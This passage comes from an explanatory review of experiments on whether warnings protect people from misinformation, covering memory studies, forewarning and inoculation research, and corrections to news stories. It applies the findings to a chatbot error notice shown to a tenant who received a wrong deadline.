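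The warning did not help people answer correctly on any of the three tests (free recall, specific questions and multiple choice), and the statistical evidence favoured no effect over a small one. The benefit on the multiple-choice test is also somewhat uncertain, because that test always came last, after people had answered the same questions in writing, and because Smołka and Rubínová added their prediction about new and familiar false details after data collection had begun.

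People who had read the warning were also less overconfident, particularly when they were moderately sure of an answer about a detail that the report had swapped with one from another mission. The difference was significant only on the multiple-choice test and came from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, a mild warning may make people less sure of their errors without helping them correct many.

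### Explaining the error and discrediting the source

Blank and Launay also looked at two features that have little to do with how precisely a warning locates the error. In one, which they call enlightenment, the experimenter explains during the experiment that the account contains false details and why they are there. After this explanation, no significant misinformation effect remained, and the difference from other warnings was significant for both true and false details (p = 0.013 and 0.019).

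For example, Oeberst and Blank (2012) tested groups of 26 students. Misled students chose the right answer 85% of the time after the explanation and 63% of the time without it. For details that nobody had contradicted, the figures were 83% and 81%.

Blank and Launay suggest that this might work because students who understand the experiment know to look for two conflicting details, and may also want to show that they can beat the trick. A bare statement that the account contains errors could just irritate students. But the evidence comes from only three papers, and Blank wrote or co-wrote two of them. When Blank and Launay analysed the data more conservatively, to allow for the same people supplying both misled and control answers, the results were no longer significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

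It is also hard to use outside a laboratory. The experimenters could explain the false details because they had planted them. A chatbot's maker could explain why chatbots make plausible mistakes, but could not tell the tenant that this particular answer contains one, or how the mistake got there.

Discrediting the source is more practical, because it requires only a reason to doubt the person who gave the account. Echterhoff, Hussy and Hirst (2005), in *How eyewitnesses resist misinformation*, used this method in several experiments. In one, students read an account of a car accident and then learned that it was the driver's own version, given in court. In the first experiment, according to Blank and Launay's figures, students with no warning endorsed 46% of the false details, compared with 32% for those who learned that the source was untrustworthy and 24% for those who learned that it was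 incompetent.

Across the review, warnings that discredited the source worked about as well as other warnings (p = 0.79 for true details and 0.99 for false ones). Discrediting the source still reduced endorsement in two experiments by Echterhoff and colleagues. In their third experiment, endorsement fell from 41% to 24% when students had a reason to doubt the source, and to 19% when they were told that the account contained errors. In their fourth, it fell from 42% to 26% and 23%, respectively. Each group had 23 to 30 people, so the small differences between the two warnings mean little.

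### What warnings do to accurate details

Warning people about a discredited witness can also make them reject accurate details from the witness's account, which is called the tainted truth effect. This could do real harm, because such a witness is usually right about most things. Echterhoff, Groll and Hirst (2007) found this effect, but their warnings also reduced false reports, from 50% of the false details to 29% in the second experiment.

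A study by Szpitalak and Polczyk (2011) shows how a drawback of this kind can fail to show up in the usual measure. The study had about 95 people in each group, and the warning said that the account contained errors.

| Correct answers | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Misled items | 48% | 58% |
| Control items | 77% | 63% |
| Gap (the misinformation effect) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average of the two | 62.5% | 60.5% |

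The misinformation effect almost vanished, but more than half of the change came from people doing worse on the control items, and their overall accuracy fell slightly. The police cadet warning had an even more extreme result, raising accuracy on misled items only from 22% to 28% while lowering accuracy on control items from 90% to 58%. These numbers are very rough because each group had only about 18 people. Blank and Launay's odds ratio for this experiment falls from about 33 to 3.6, and hardly any of that fall reflects better memory.

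Most experiments did not go this way. On the averages in the last section, warnings raised accuracy on misled items by 11.8 points and lowered it on control items by 3.3, though the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, whether a warning helps overall depends on how many of the details are false. The break-even point is 3.3 ÷ (11.8 + 3.3), or about 22%. In many experiments, half of the questions involve false details, so a warning clearly helps overall. If only 5% of the details in an account were false, the same averages would mean that a warning lowered overall accuracy by about 2.5 points. This calculation is rough, since people might react differently to an account that is nearly all true, but it shows why warnings that work in the laboratory may not help with a source that is usually right.

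Smołka and Rubínová also tested for tainted truth by having the report of the first mission repeat some details correctly. On the multiple-choice test, people chose the right answer for 74.5% of these details without a warning and 72% with one. For details that the report had mentioned only vaguely, the warned group was right more often (64.5% against 58.5%). The main analysis found no significant loss from the warning on the repeated details. A second planned analysis found some evidence of a loss, but only on the multiple-choice test.

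A warning about particular questions should avoid the problem, because it gives people no reason to doubt anything else. But the descriptions Higham and colleagues used never repeated the true details they tested, so their experiments don't show whether it does.

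## Memory experiments on when the warning comes

In 2020, psychologists at Tufts University compared pre-warnings and post-warnings directly and found little difference. How soon a post-warning follows the false information may matter more. Higham and colleagues, however, sum up the research on pre-warnings as showing that they are generally very effective, and describe the evidence on post-warnings as more mixed. A pre-warning has the advantage that people can look out for errors as they read and have nothing to undo afterwards.

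### The police cadet and the slow readers

Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982) showed people pictures of a burglary, had them read a paragraph about it that contained four false details, and then tested their memory. They warned some people about the inexperienced police cadet just before the paragraph and others only after it.

Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) reported in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* that people who got the early warning remembered the burglary more accurately than people who got no warning. In Blank and Launay's figures, the late warning helped very little on the misled items, though a moderate benefit could have gone undetected in groups that small.

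Greene and colleagues also found that people who were warned beforehand read the paragraph more slowly, and concluded that these readers were using the extra time to scrutinise it. A warning given after the reading can't have this effect.

Tousignant and colleagues then tested whether slow reading protects people even without a warning, in four experiments with 570 people. In the first, 180 students watched slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet and then read an account of the theft on a computer, one sentence at a time. Half of the students read a version with seven of the tested details wrong, such as a restaurant sign where the slides had shown a tavern sign. These students made errors on 44% of the questions about those details, compared with 29% for the other half. Among the misled students, slower readers resisted the false details better. In the second experiment, slower readers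 were also more likely to notice a contradiction.

Slow readers might just be careful people, so in the last two experiments Tousignant and colleagues asked some students to read slowly and others to read quickly. Those asked to read slowly noticed more contradictions and were less misled.

These results make it plausible that a warning slows people's reading, that slower reading helps them notice contradictions, and that noticing a contradiction protects the memory. But neither team measured all three effects in the same people.

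### Before or after the same narrative

In *Protecting memory from misinformation*, Karanian, Rabb and colleagues (2020) directly compared warnings given before and after misinformation. Across two experiments at Tufts, 161 people watched a silent film of a crime, heard a partly false narrative about it and took a memory test. The researchers randomly assigned them to get a warning before the narrative, after it or not at all. According to Tufts University's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy*, both warnings made people less susceptible to the false details, and the timing made little difference.

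The Tufts warning was firmer than the one about the cadet, which may be why it also worked when given afterwards. The experimenters said that they did not know where the narrative came from and "were unable to verify the accuracy of the narrative". They then asked people to answer only from the film.

The two warnings could produce equal scores in different ways. A pre-warned person still remembers the warning at the test, so a pre-warning could take effect only then, as a post-warning does, or it could change how people listen to the narrative. In the second 2020 experiment, people took the final test in a brain scanner. Both warnings increased activity in visual areas during the test and reduced it in auditory areas, as if people were relying more on their memory of the silent film and less on their memory of the spoken narrative.

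*Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (Karanian, Thomas and Race, 2024) analysed the scans taken during the narrative in that experiment. It compared 21 people who got the pre-warning with 22 who got none. Everybody had watched 22 minutes of the film *Rififi*, in which burglars rob a jewellery store, and had taken a first test on 24 details. The narrative then described a third of these details correctly, a third incorrectly and a third vaguely. For example, the burglars tied a rope to an umbrella, which the narrative called a "bucket" for some people and an "object" for others.

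| Final test | No warning | Pre-warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, narrative accurate | 82% | 78% |
| Right answer, narrative vague | 63% | 64% |
| Right answer, narrative false | 37% | 59% |
| False detail chosen, narrative false | 52% | 29% |

The gap between vague and false details shrank from 26 points to 5, which is a large benefit. Karanian and colleagues also report that the warning did not harm memory for accurately narrated details, because the 4-point drop was not significant. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because with groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 10.

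### What the scans can show

When a sentence contradicted the film, the warned group had more activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the frontal lobe that other studies link to storing the source of information. The groups did not clearly differ for accurate or vague sentences. Throughout the narrative, the warned group also had less activity in a left frontal area, which Karanian and colleagues interpret as reduced attention. They suggest that warned people listened less closely overall but noticed the contradictions and remembered where they had heard them.

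Greene's readers, by contrast, seem to have paid more attention. The results may be compatible, because readers can slow down at a suspicious sentence, while Karanian's listeners had to keep up with the recording.

The scans are good evidence that a pre-warning has some effect before the test, since people were randomly assigned to get it and the groups already differed while they listened. But extra activity in the inferior frontal gyrus doesn't establish what that effect was, because the region is active in many tasks, including holding back a response. Karanian and colleagues had also predicted a difference in the hippocampus, which is central to forming memories, but found none.

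People with more activity in the right frontal area also tended to answer more of the contradicted questions correctly (a correlation of 0.42). But this correlation is across both groups combined, and the warned group was higher on both measures. That difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.25, even if activity and accuracy were unrelated within each group.

Karanian and colleagues argue that their results refute the idea that false details overwrite true ones. The success of the post-warning in 2020 supports their argument, but the pre-warning result doesn't, because the overwriting theory also predicts that pre-warnings will work.

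### When an early test backfires

All the people in the 2024 analysis had taken a memory test before they heard the narrative. In 2009, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich reported that people who took an early test were later more likely to accept false details, an effect psychologists call retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. This is surprising because recalling something usually strengthens the memory, which should protect people against false details.

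The same three researchers looked for the cause in *Testing promotes eyewitness accuracy with a warning* (Thomas, Bulevich and Chan, 2010). They had 80 students watch an episode of the television series *24*. Half then took a recall test on 24 details from it while the others played Tetris. About 20 minutes later, everyone heard a narrative with eight of the details wrong. For instance, it replaced the hypodermic syringe that a terrorist uses to knock out a flight attendant with a chloroform rag. The researchers then told half of each group that nobody had been able to verify the narrative, and everyone took the final test.

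| Details that the narrative got wrong | No early test | Early test |
|---|---|---|
| True detail recalled, no warning | 44% | 28% |
| True detail recalled, post-warning | 58% | 69% |
| False detail reported, no warning | 30% | 48% |
| False detail reported, post-warning | 19% | 20% |

Taking the early test hurt students' performance when they got no warning, but students who took it and were warned did best of all. Unwarned students who had taken the test were also more confident in their false answers, averaging 92% compared with 58% for those who had not. After a warning, the averages were 61% for those who had taken the test and 63% for those who had not.

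Thomas and colleagues think the early test makes people pay more attention to the tested details when the narrative mentions them. A student who has just answered a question about the flight attendant will listen for that part and learn "chloroform rag" particularly well. At the final test, the rag comes to mind at once and the student stops searching. A warning keeps the student searching, which lets them find the original memory that the early test strengthened.

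In their second experiment, which used a recognition test, the warning helped only the students who had taken the early test. Those students' accuracy on the misleading questions was 67% with a warning and 41% without. The other students' accuracy was 59% with a warning and 62% without.

Eakin, Schreiber and Sergent-Marshall (2003) had found warnings much less effective against false details that came easily to mind. They made some false details easier to recall by presenting them twice, once in the narrative and again on a test where the only other option was something new. Warnings helped against false details that had appeared once but not against the repeated ones, even when the warning named the false detail.

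The two results probably differ because Thomas's students had practised recalling the episode itself, whereas the extra test in Eakin's experiment gave students practice only with the false details. A warning can prompt people to search their memory, but it won't help much if they can find only the false detail. Similarly, a tenant who rereads the chatbot's wrong deadline a few times before writing to the landlord is practising only that deadline.

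### A warning that comes a day or two late

In these experiments, the post-warning came within minutes of the false account. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025) instead spread the procedure over several days in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*. People watched the *Rififi* clip online. A day later, they took an early test or played a game, and then heard the narrative. In the first experiment, with 122 people in the analysis, the warning and the final test followed shortly afterwards. In the second, with 123 people, both came a day later.

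The table covers only the people who took the early test.

| Details that the narrative got wrong | No warning | Post-warning |
|---|---|---|
| True detail recalled, same day | 23% | 36% |
| True detail recalled, a day later | 32% | 37% |
| False detail reported, same day | 58% | 38% |
| False detail reported, a day later | 51% | 37% |

Wulff and colleagues found that warnings had a significant benefit on the same day but not a day later, and concluded that the delay had made the warning ineffective. But warned people still reported 14 points fewer false details after the delay, compared with 20 points fewer on the same day, and these figures are uncertain enough that the difference between them could easily be chance. The study also delayed the warning and the test together, so it can't show which delay was responsible for any loss of benefit.

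Chan, O'Donnell and Manley (2022), in *Warning Weakens Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility Only When it is Given Shortly After Misinformation*, ran three experiments that separated the delay before the warning from the delay between the warning and the final test. A warning soon after the false account removed the extra suggestibility, whether the test came immediately or 48 hours later, but a warning 48 hours after the false account did not. This is better evidence that the delay before the warning matters, and it shows that a prompt warning can keep working for two days.

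Chan and colleagues compare a warning to the instruction in directed-forgetting experiments, where people study some material and are then told they can forget it, which they do fairly well. If the warning comes right after the narrative, people can easily identify the narrative as what they just heard and disregard it. Two days later, the film and the narrative are both old memories, and people may find it harder to tell them apart.

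Wulff and colleagues also raise the possibility that the false details altered memories of the original details during the delay or made them inaccessible. The 48-hour experiments are evidence against simple fading, since people who were warned promptly could still answer correctly two days later. But they don't rule out a change that a prompt warning prevents.

A late correction can still work if it explains more. When Oeberst and Blank explained their whole deception to people, the misinformation effect disappeared even after five weeks. Their experiments differed from Chan's in other ways, so the fuller explanation may not be the only reason.

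### The fifty-year review

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, the largest review of the effect, supports the effectiveness of post-warnings but gives less support to retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. The abstract reports no result for pre-warnings, so it doesn't show which timing works better.

The effect was not significantly larger or smaller when people took a test after the event. An earlier version of the review noted that this conflicts with the findings on retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Thomas and colleagues gave everybody the same episode and narrative and changed only the early test and the warning, while the review compared experiments with different events, delays and kinds of test. An early test could do harm in some of these experiments and good in others, and the two would cancel out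 in the average.

The review's average misinformation effect of 0.735 standard deviations, from 1,998 effect sizes, calls for some caution despite its narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.663 to 0.808. The average was 0.739 in the version with 433 studies and 0.659 in a later version with 432, both with much wider confidence intervals. About 92% of the variation between results is beyond what chance would produce, and the review suggests treating the misinformation effect as a family of related effects.

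### One warning about one account

In theory, an AI error notice comes at the right time for a tenant who reads it along with the answer.

In other respects the tenant's position is very different from that of the people in these experiments. An experimenter gave them each warning once, about a single account, and they knew that their memory of an event was being tested. The Tufts warning also named the film as something to rely on instead, while an AI error notice names no alternative.

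The test questions also directed people to the errors. Only eight of the 115 sentences in Wulff's narrative were false, or about 7%, but a third of the questions were about those eight. People therefore didn't have to find the false sentences themselves, and a warning only had to make them think harder when answering those questions. The tenant has no such question to draw attention to the deadline.

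Karanian has proposed that police could warn witnesses at the end of a first interview about unreliable information they might meet later, in the news, on social media or from other witnesses. This use of a warning is closer to an AI notice. It would have to stay effective for days and cover sources nobody could name in advance. The Tufts pre-warning came immediately before one narrative, so its success is only weak evidence that the police version would work. It is even weaker evidence for a notice that people have already seen under hundreds of answers, most of them correct.

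## Experiments on forewarning and inoculation against persuasion

Persuasive speeches are often about questions with no right answer, so experimenters measure how far a speech moves people's opinions. A warning counts as a success if people end up closer to the view they started with. This doesn't measure accuracy, because people can resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

These experiments use two kinds of warning. A warning of intent tells people that somebody is about to try to change their minds. A warning of topic and stance tells them what the speaker will argue, for instance that their university should make final-year students sit a comprehensive exam. Only the second kind lets people prepare a reply, because they need to know what they are replying to. People who get only a warning of intent can still listen more critically once the speech begins. They may also refuse to change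 their minds, without thinking about the topic, because they dislike being pushed, which psychologists call reactance.

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments on both kinds of warning. Across 17 studies, people who were warned moved 0.38 standard deviations less towards the speaker's position than people who heard the same message without a warning (95% interval 0.28 to 0.48). The kind of warning made almost no difference. The effect averaged 0.45 for warnings of intent alone, 0.42 for topic and stance, and 0.39 for all three together. If reactance were the main cause, warnings of intent should have been clearly more effective.

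The warnings did not fully prevent persuasion. In seven studies that included a group who never heard the message, warned listeners ended up an average of 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than that group, although this estimate is uncertain. In Fukada's 1986 experiment, warned people moved 0.54 standard deviations less than unwarned people but ended up 0.85 closer to the speaker's position than people who heard nothing. The unwarned group had therefore moved by about 1.39, and the warning prevented roughly two-fifths of that shift.

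### Time to prepare a reply

Freedman and Sears (1965) tested whether people use the time between a warning and a message. They warned high school students that they would hear a talk against teenage driving, some just before the talk and others several minutes earlier, and measured their opinions afterwards. By Wood and Quinn's figures, the students with the late warning ended up 0.16 standard deviations closer to the speaker's view than students who heard no talk, and those with the early warning 0.09 closer. The difference is small, and neither figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. The students with the early warning also spent a minute or two of the wait on a questionnaire, which may have kept them from thinking about driving.

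The evidence that a delay between warning and message helps is stronger when experiments are combined. Wood and Quinn pooled the three that varied the delay, including this one, and found 0.34 standard deviations more resistance when people had 2 to 10 minutes (interval 0.14 to 0.53). In one of them, Hass and Grady's 1975 experiment, warned listeners moved 0.41 standard deviations less than unwarned ones when the message came at once, and 0.76 less after a delay. All three experiments used topics that affected their audiences, such as bus fares or exams. In studies that measured opinions before the message arrived, mostly on topics that mattered less to people, a delay made no clear difference. Wood and Quinn argue that a delay lets people think about the topic but doesn't motivate them to do so.

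Petty and Cacioppo (1977) studied what people do between a warning and the message. They warned students of a speech in favour of comprehensive exams, gave them a few minutes, and asked them to write down their thoughts before it began. The students mostly built up their own side and argued against the speaker's. After the speech, they were further from the speaker's position than students who had not heard it, by 0.74 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. Thinking about the issue beforehand had apparently pushed them away from the speaker's position.

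The writing alone could have caused this. In their second experiment, Petty and Cacioppo therefore had some students write down their thoughts about the topic without knowing that a speech was coming, and these students resisted about as well. So the warning seems to matter mainly because it prompts people to think, which other prompts can also do.

Wood and Quinn's averages for different conditions fit this account. In the table, a plus sign means warned people were closer to the speaker's position than the comparison group was, and a minus sign means they were further away.

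| Warned people | Opinion before the message | Opinion after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the main studies | +0.37 | −0.38 |
| The topic affected them directly | −0.31 | −0.92 |
| The topic mattered little to them | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| They listed their thoughts first | −0.02 | −0.64 |
| Another task distracted them after the warning | +0.60 | +0.20 |

In the last column, the warning had no detectable effect when people had no stake in the topic or were distracted by another task. But each of these rows comes from only two to six experiments, and their results vary widely. The −0.92 for topics that affected people directly averages results from −0.17 to −2.70, and the two most extreme come from one 1992 paper by Chen and colleagues. One of the six experiments found the opposite pattern, with more resistance on annual X-rays than on the election of a disliked politician.

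### Agreeing before the message arrives

Surprisingly, warned people moved towards the speaker's position before they had heard any arguments. The average shift across 20 studies was 0.37 standard deviations, the first figure in the table.

McGuire and Millman suggested in 1965 that people who expect to lose an argument agree in advance to avoid looking gullible, since they can then tell themselves that the speaker never changed their mind. Several results support this. People shifted toward the speaker's view by 0.71 when they expected an expert, but did not shift when they expected someone like themselves (−0.04). The shift nearly vanished (0.08) when the experimenter said that the message was cancelled. In McGuire and Millman's own experiment, warned people had moved 0.24 before the message, but afterwards they were no closer to the speaker than people who had read it without a warning.

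Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that people move towards the middle of the scale to seem reasonable. Both explanations predict the same movement in these studies, because the speakers always took the opposite side. Wood and Quinn prefer the first explanation, partly because people hardly moved (0.11) when the warning gave the topic but not the speaker's side. But that average comes from three studies with 77 warned people in all, and its interval (−0.25 to 0.46) includes a shift as large as the overall one. Cialdini's explanation also fits two experiments in which some people expected to discuss the topic with an opponent. They shifted by 0.87, compared with 0.29 for people who expected to give their opinion privately, and Wood and Quinn accept that a wish to make a good impression may have contributed.

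An AI error notice is unlikely to cause early agreement, since it draws attention to the source's weakness and not its expertise. It could plausibly prompt some thinking, and the tenant has a motive (the deposit) and as much time as they like. But unlike the students, who could list reasons for their views on exams, the tenant has nothing to base a counterargument on.

### What refutation adds to a warning

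McGuire's inoculation theory deals with people who have few arguments to defend their beliefs. He began with beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People hold these beliefs confidently but have never had to defend them, so they are vulnerable to counterarguments, as someone who grew up without germs would be to disease.

A warning alone may do little in that situation. McGuire and Papageorgis (1962) warned 24 people that a message would try to change their minds. By Wood and Quinn's figures, these people resisted no better than 24 others who weren't warned (a difference of 0.02). With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

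Inoculation adds two things to the warning. With the toothbrushing belief, it could go like this:

1. Threat. The person learns that the belief is open to attack. This is the forewarning, and it supplies the motive.
2. Weakened argument. The person reads a brief objection, for instance that frequent brushing wears away the enamel.
3. Refutation. The person reads a reply, for instance that a soft brush and light pressure do no harm.

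When the full attack comes, perhaps days later, the person has a reason to resist it, a reply to one of its arguments and some idea of how to reply to the rest. The second and third steps provide counterarguments, which Petty and Cacioppo's students had to think of themselves.

The standard summary of the older research is *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, by Banas and Rains (2010). It covers 54 comparisons and finds that inoculated people resisted a later attack on their views better than people who got nothing, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Inoculation also worked better than giving people more arguments for their own side. Refuting one set of arguments protected people about as well against new arguments as against the refuted ones, so inoculated people do more than repeat memorised replies. But people who felt more threatened did not resist significantly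 better, which is a problem for the theory because it holds that resistance starts with feeling threatened.

The 0.43 for inoculation is only slightly higher than the 0.38 for a warning alone, but the comparison is biased against inoculation. Wood and Quinn included only experiments in which people expected the message within 15 minutes, while inoculation researchers often wait days or weeks before presenting the persuasive message. The topics were also different.

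A fairer test gives some people a warning and others a warning with a refutation, then shows both groups the same misinformation. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues ran this test on about 2,000 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). They told participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and measured how much participants' estimates of that agreement rose. Some also read about a petition whose organisers claim that thousands of scientists disagree.

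| What people read | Rise in estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| The 97% figure only | 20 points |
| The 97% figure, then the petition | about 0 |
| The figure and a general warning, then the petition | 6 to 7 points |
| The figure, the warning and a refutation, then the petition | 13 points |

The petition cancelled the entire benefit of telling people the true figure. A warning that politically motivated groups mislead the public about scientific disagreement preserved about a third of that benefit. Adding a refutation, which pointed out that some of the signatures were fake (including Charles Darwin's) and that hardly any of the signatories were climate scientists, preserved about two-thirds. This is good evidence that a refutation adds something to a warning. But the method is difficult to copy, because the researchers knew exactly which false claim people were about to read.

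*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* addresses the same question statistically. In a randomised trial, researchers measured how threatened players felt and how much they knew about persuasive tricks. The paper attributes players' better ability to tell misinformation from accurate information to that knowledge, which fits the weak results for threat in Banas and Rains's review. This evidence is less convincing than the climate experiment because the researchers did not vary threat and knowledge separately, and players who learned more from the game may have differed in other ways.

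### Inoculation against techniques

Nobody can refute every false claim in advance, so one approach is to inoculate people against the methods that misleading messages share, such as emotional language, conspiracy theories and attempts to set groups against each other. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, call this technique-based inoculation, in contrast to the issue-based kind that McGuire used.

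Their main tool is *Bad News*, an online game that takes about 15 minutes. Players take the role of someone who spreads fake news and learn six common techniques by using them. The game provides the weakened dose of misinformation, but players work out much of the defence themselves, without reading refutations of particular claims.

Across two experiments with 2,188 people, Roozenbeek and colleagues found that players became more resistant to misinformation that had gone viral on social media, at least when it used techniques from the game. Such misinformation is a harder test than headlines written for an experiment. But the participants had come to the game's own website and chosen to spend a quarter of an hour learning about fake news, so other people might learn less from the game.

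Technique-based inoculation suits deliberate manipulation, which often has a recognisable style. The tenant's wrong deadline is one number in a calm paragraph, with no outrage or conspiracy, so a reader who had learned to spot all six techniques would find nothing to object to. An inoculation for AI answers would need to teach something else, such as which kinds of statement chatbots tend to get wrong. Spearing and colleagues have tried one against misleading AI text.

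### Forgetting the lesson

Most studies of inoculation test people straight afterwards. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 participants, includes 35 that measured the effect immediately. Only the other seven can help answer the most important practical question, whether people still use the lesson when they next meet misinformation.

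Maertens and colleagues have the best evidence on how long inoculation lasts, in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025). They preregistered their predictions and methods for five experiments with 11,759 people in all. They inoculated people with a text, a video or a game, and tested them again after various delays. Texts and videos could still protect people a month later, but the effect of the game seemed to fade faster.

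Protection might fade because people forget what they learned, or because they remember it but lose the motivation to apply it. Maertens and colleagues propose a model that includes both, but they found that memory was more important. A correlation between remembering the lesson and resisting misinformation would be weak evidence for this, because people who remember the lesson might simply be more attentive. The booster experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers decided who got a booster. A short booster that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened their fading protection.

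The result for games is the least certain. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* reports that more people than expected dropped out of the game experiment, which left it smaller than planned. It also reports that short videos worked as well as long ones. According to the summary, the researchers caution that comparing inoculation to vaccines makes it sound more effective than it is, since its protection is more modest and fades fairly quickly without reinforcement.

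If forgetting is the main problem, a notice under every answer has an advantage over a one-time lesson. But a booster works by reminding people of something they have learned, such as how a trick works. The AI error notice can only remind users that chatbots make mistakes, which most of them already know.

### Better judgement or more doubt

Many early studies of inoculation games measured only whether players got better at recognising fakes. For example, in *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) had 196 people judge 18 fake headlines before and after playing either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. Those who played *Bad News* improved more and also became more confident. But people who had only learned to distrust every headline would have improved too, because all 18 were fake. Of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis, 31 measured how credible people found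 misinformation, and only 12 measured credibility discernment, or how well people told real information from misinformation.

*Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed data from fewer than ten earlier studies using signal detection methods, which separate discernment from response bias. When the true and false items were comparable, players of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, were no better at telling them apart than before. They had become more conservative, calling more items false, including true ones. If this is right, the games had the same effect as a strong general warning.

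Stafford's newsletter article on the dispute, *Helping people spot misinformation*, cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues as independent support. The study also found that people became more sceptical of true information. But it tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, so its results are only indirect evidence about games.

Van der Linden and other researchers behind inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which applied the same kind of method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discernment without raising response bias, and Simchon and colleagues conclude that inoculation does not damage trust in credible news.

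| | Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Simchon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies re-analysed | Fewer than ten | 33 |
| Type of inoculation | Games | Games and videos |
| Discernment | No improvement with comparable items | Improved |
| Response bias | More items called false | No increase |

The larger analysis deserves more weight, but not four times as much. Stafford points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group, so a flaw in the group's methods could affect all of them, and adding studies would not remove it. Stafford has no evidence of one, but suggests that the false items might have been unrealistically easy to recognise.

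An invented example shows how this could produce both results. Suppose a game teaches people to reject any headline with emotional language. In one test, 80% of the false headlines and 10% of the true ones are emotional, so a player who applies the rule will show excellent discernment. In another test, the researchers have matched the headlines for style, and 40% of each kind are emotional. The same player will now reject false and true headlines at the same rate, which shows no discernment. Whether the rule improves judgement depends on how the false and true headlines differ.

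Two later sets of trials measured outcomes that could have shown whether people had simply become more sceptical of everything. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three preregistered trials of *Bad Vaxx*, a game about the techniques of vaccine misinformation, with 2,326 people. Across the three trials combined, both versions of the game made players better at distinguishing vaccine misinformation from other content, and the version in which they fought misinformation worked better than the one in which they spread it. Roozenbeek and van der Linden also worked on these trials, so Stafford's objection still applies.

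*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a more modest effect. Participants judged true and false statements that supported climate action, and true and false statements that favoured delay. An inoculation focused on accuracy helped them judge the false statements favouring delay, by 0.11 standard deviations, but made no meaningful difference to the other three kinds. General scepticism would also have lowered belief in the true statements, so this small benefit looks like real discernment, although the analysis was exploratory.

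Inoculation probably helps people tell true messages from false ones when the false ones have features that people can learn to recognise. Researchers still disagree about how much it helps when false messages lack such features, as with the tenant's deadline.

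## Experiments on warnings attached to news stories and videos

News readers usually have no memory of the events in a story to check it against, so a warning has to affect what they believe. Even a clear correction often works only partly. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read that a warehouse fire had started near volatile materials in a closet, and later read that the closet had been empty. They remembered the correction but still used the volatile materials to explain, for instance, why the fire was so intense. The usual explanation for this effect, called continued influence, is that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of the event, and they would rather keep a discredited cause than have none.

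### Warnings that come with a correction

In 2010, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested whether a warning at the start could weaken continued influence. They gave 125 students 14 short messages about a minibus crash. The fourth message described the passengers as elderly people returning to a nursing home. For four of the five groups, the eleventh message said that the passengers weren't elderly. Fifteen minutes later, the students answered questions such as why the rescuers had struggled to get people out. The researchers counted every answer that relied on the passengers' age.

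One group first read a general warning that the media "sometimes does not check facts before publishing". Another read a detailed warning that explained continued influence, gave two examples (including the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction) and told the students not to rely on outdated information. A third group got no warning, but their correction gave a replacement account, in which the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party.

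| What students read | References to old age | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, never corrected | 5.06 | – |
| Claim, then correction | 4.04 | 20% |
| General warning, claim, correction | 3.36 | 34% |
| Detailed warning, claim, correction | 2.12 | 58% |
| Claim, then correction with a replacement | 2.22 | 56% |

A score of zero would mean no influence, because students in a later experiment who read about hockey players from the start never referred to old age.

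Compared with the correction alone, the general warning cut the references by 17% and the detailed one by 48%. The 17% difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32), as each group had only 25 students. The general warning looked effective among students who remembered the correction, but picking out those students afterwards weakens the comparison. The detailed warning may also have worked partly because its last sentence told students exactly which mistake to avoid, while the general warning only asked them to read and answer carefully.

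Neither warning had a visible downside. Warned students remembered the story's other facts about as well as unwarned students and wrote answers of similar length.

A second experiment combined the detailed warning with the hockey players. The average number of references to old age fell to 1.04, but 17 of the 42 students still made at least one. The researchers asked 17 of the 42 whether they had believed the correction. The ten who believed it made about as many references on average (1.30) as the seven who had doubts (1.29), so disbelief doesn't seem to explain the remaining influence, although these groups are very small.

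In the first experiment, all the warned students also got a correction that identified the false claim, and the detailed warning helped them use it. The tenant gets a notice but no correction, so the best result in the table is weak evidence of what the notice could do alone.

### Discrediting the source

Warnings that discredit a witness worked about as well as other warnings in the memory experiments. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) tested the same approach on news articles. In the first experiment, 292 people each read five invented articles, one in each of five versions. In three versions of one article, a health researcher claimed that a blood-pressure drug also treated menopause symptoms, and a gynaecologist then said that the claim was false, that the researcher had taken undisclosed funding from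 the drug's maker, or both. The fourth version left the claim unchallenged, and the fifth omitted it.

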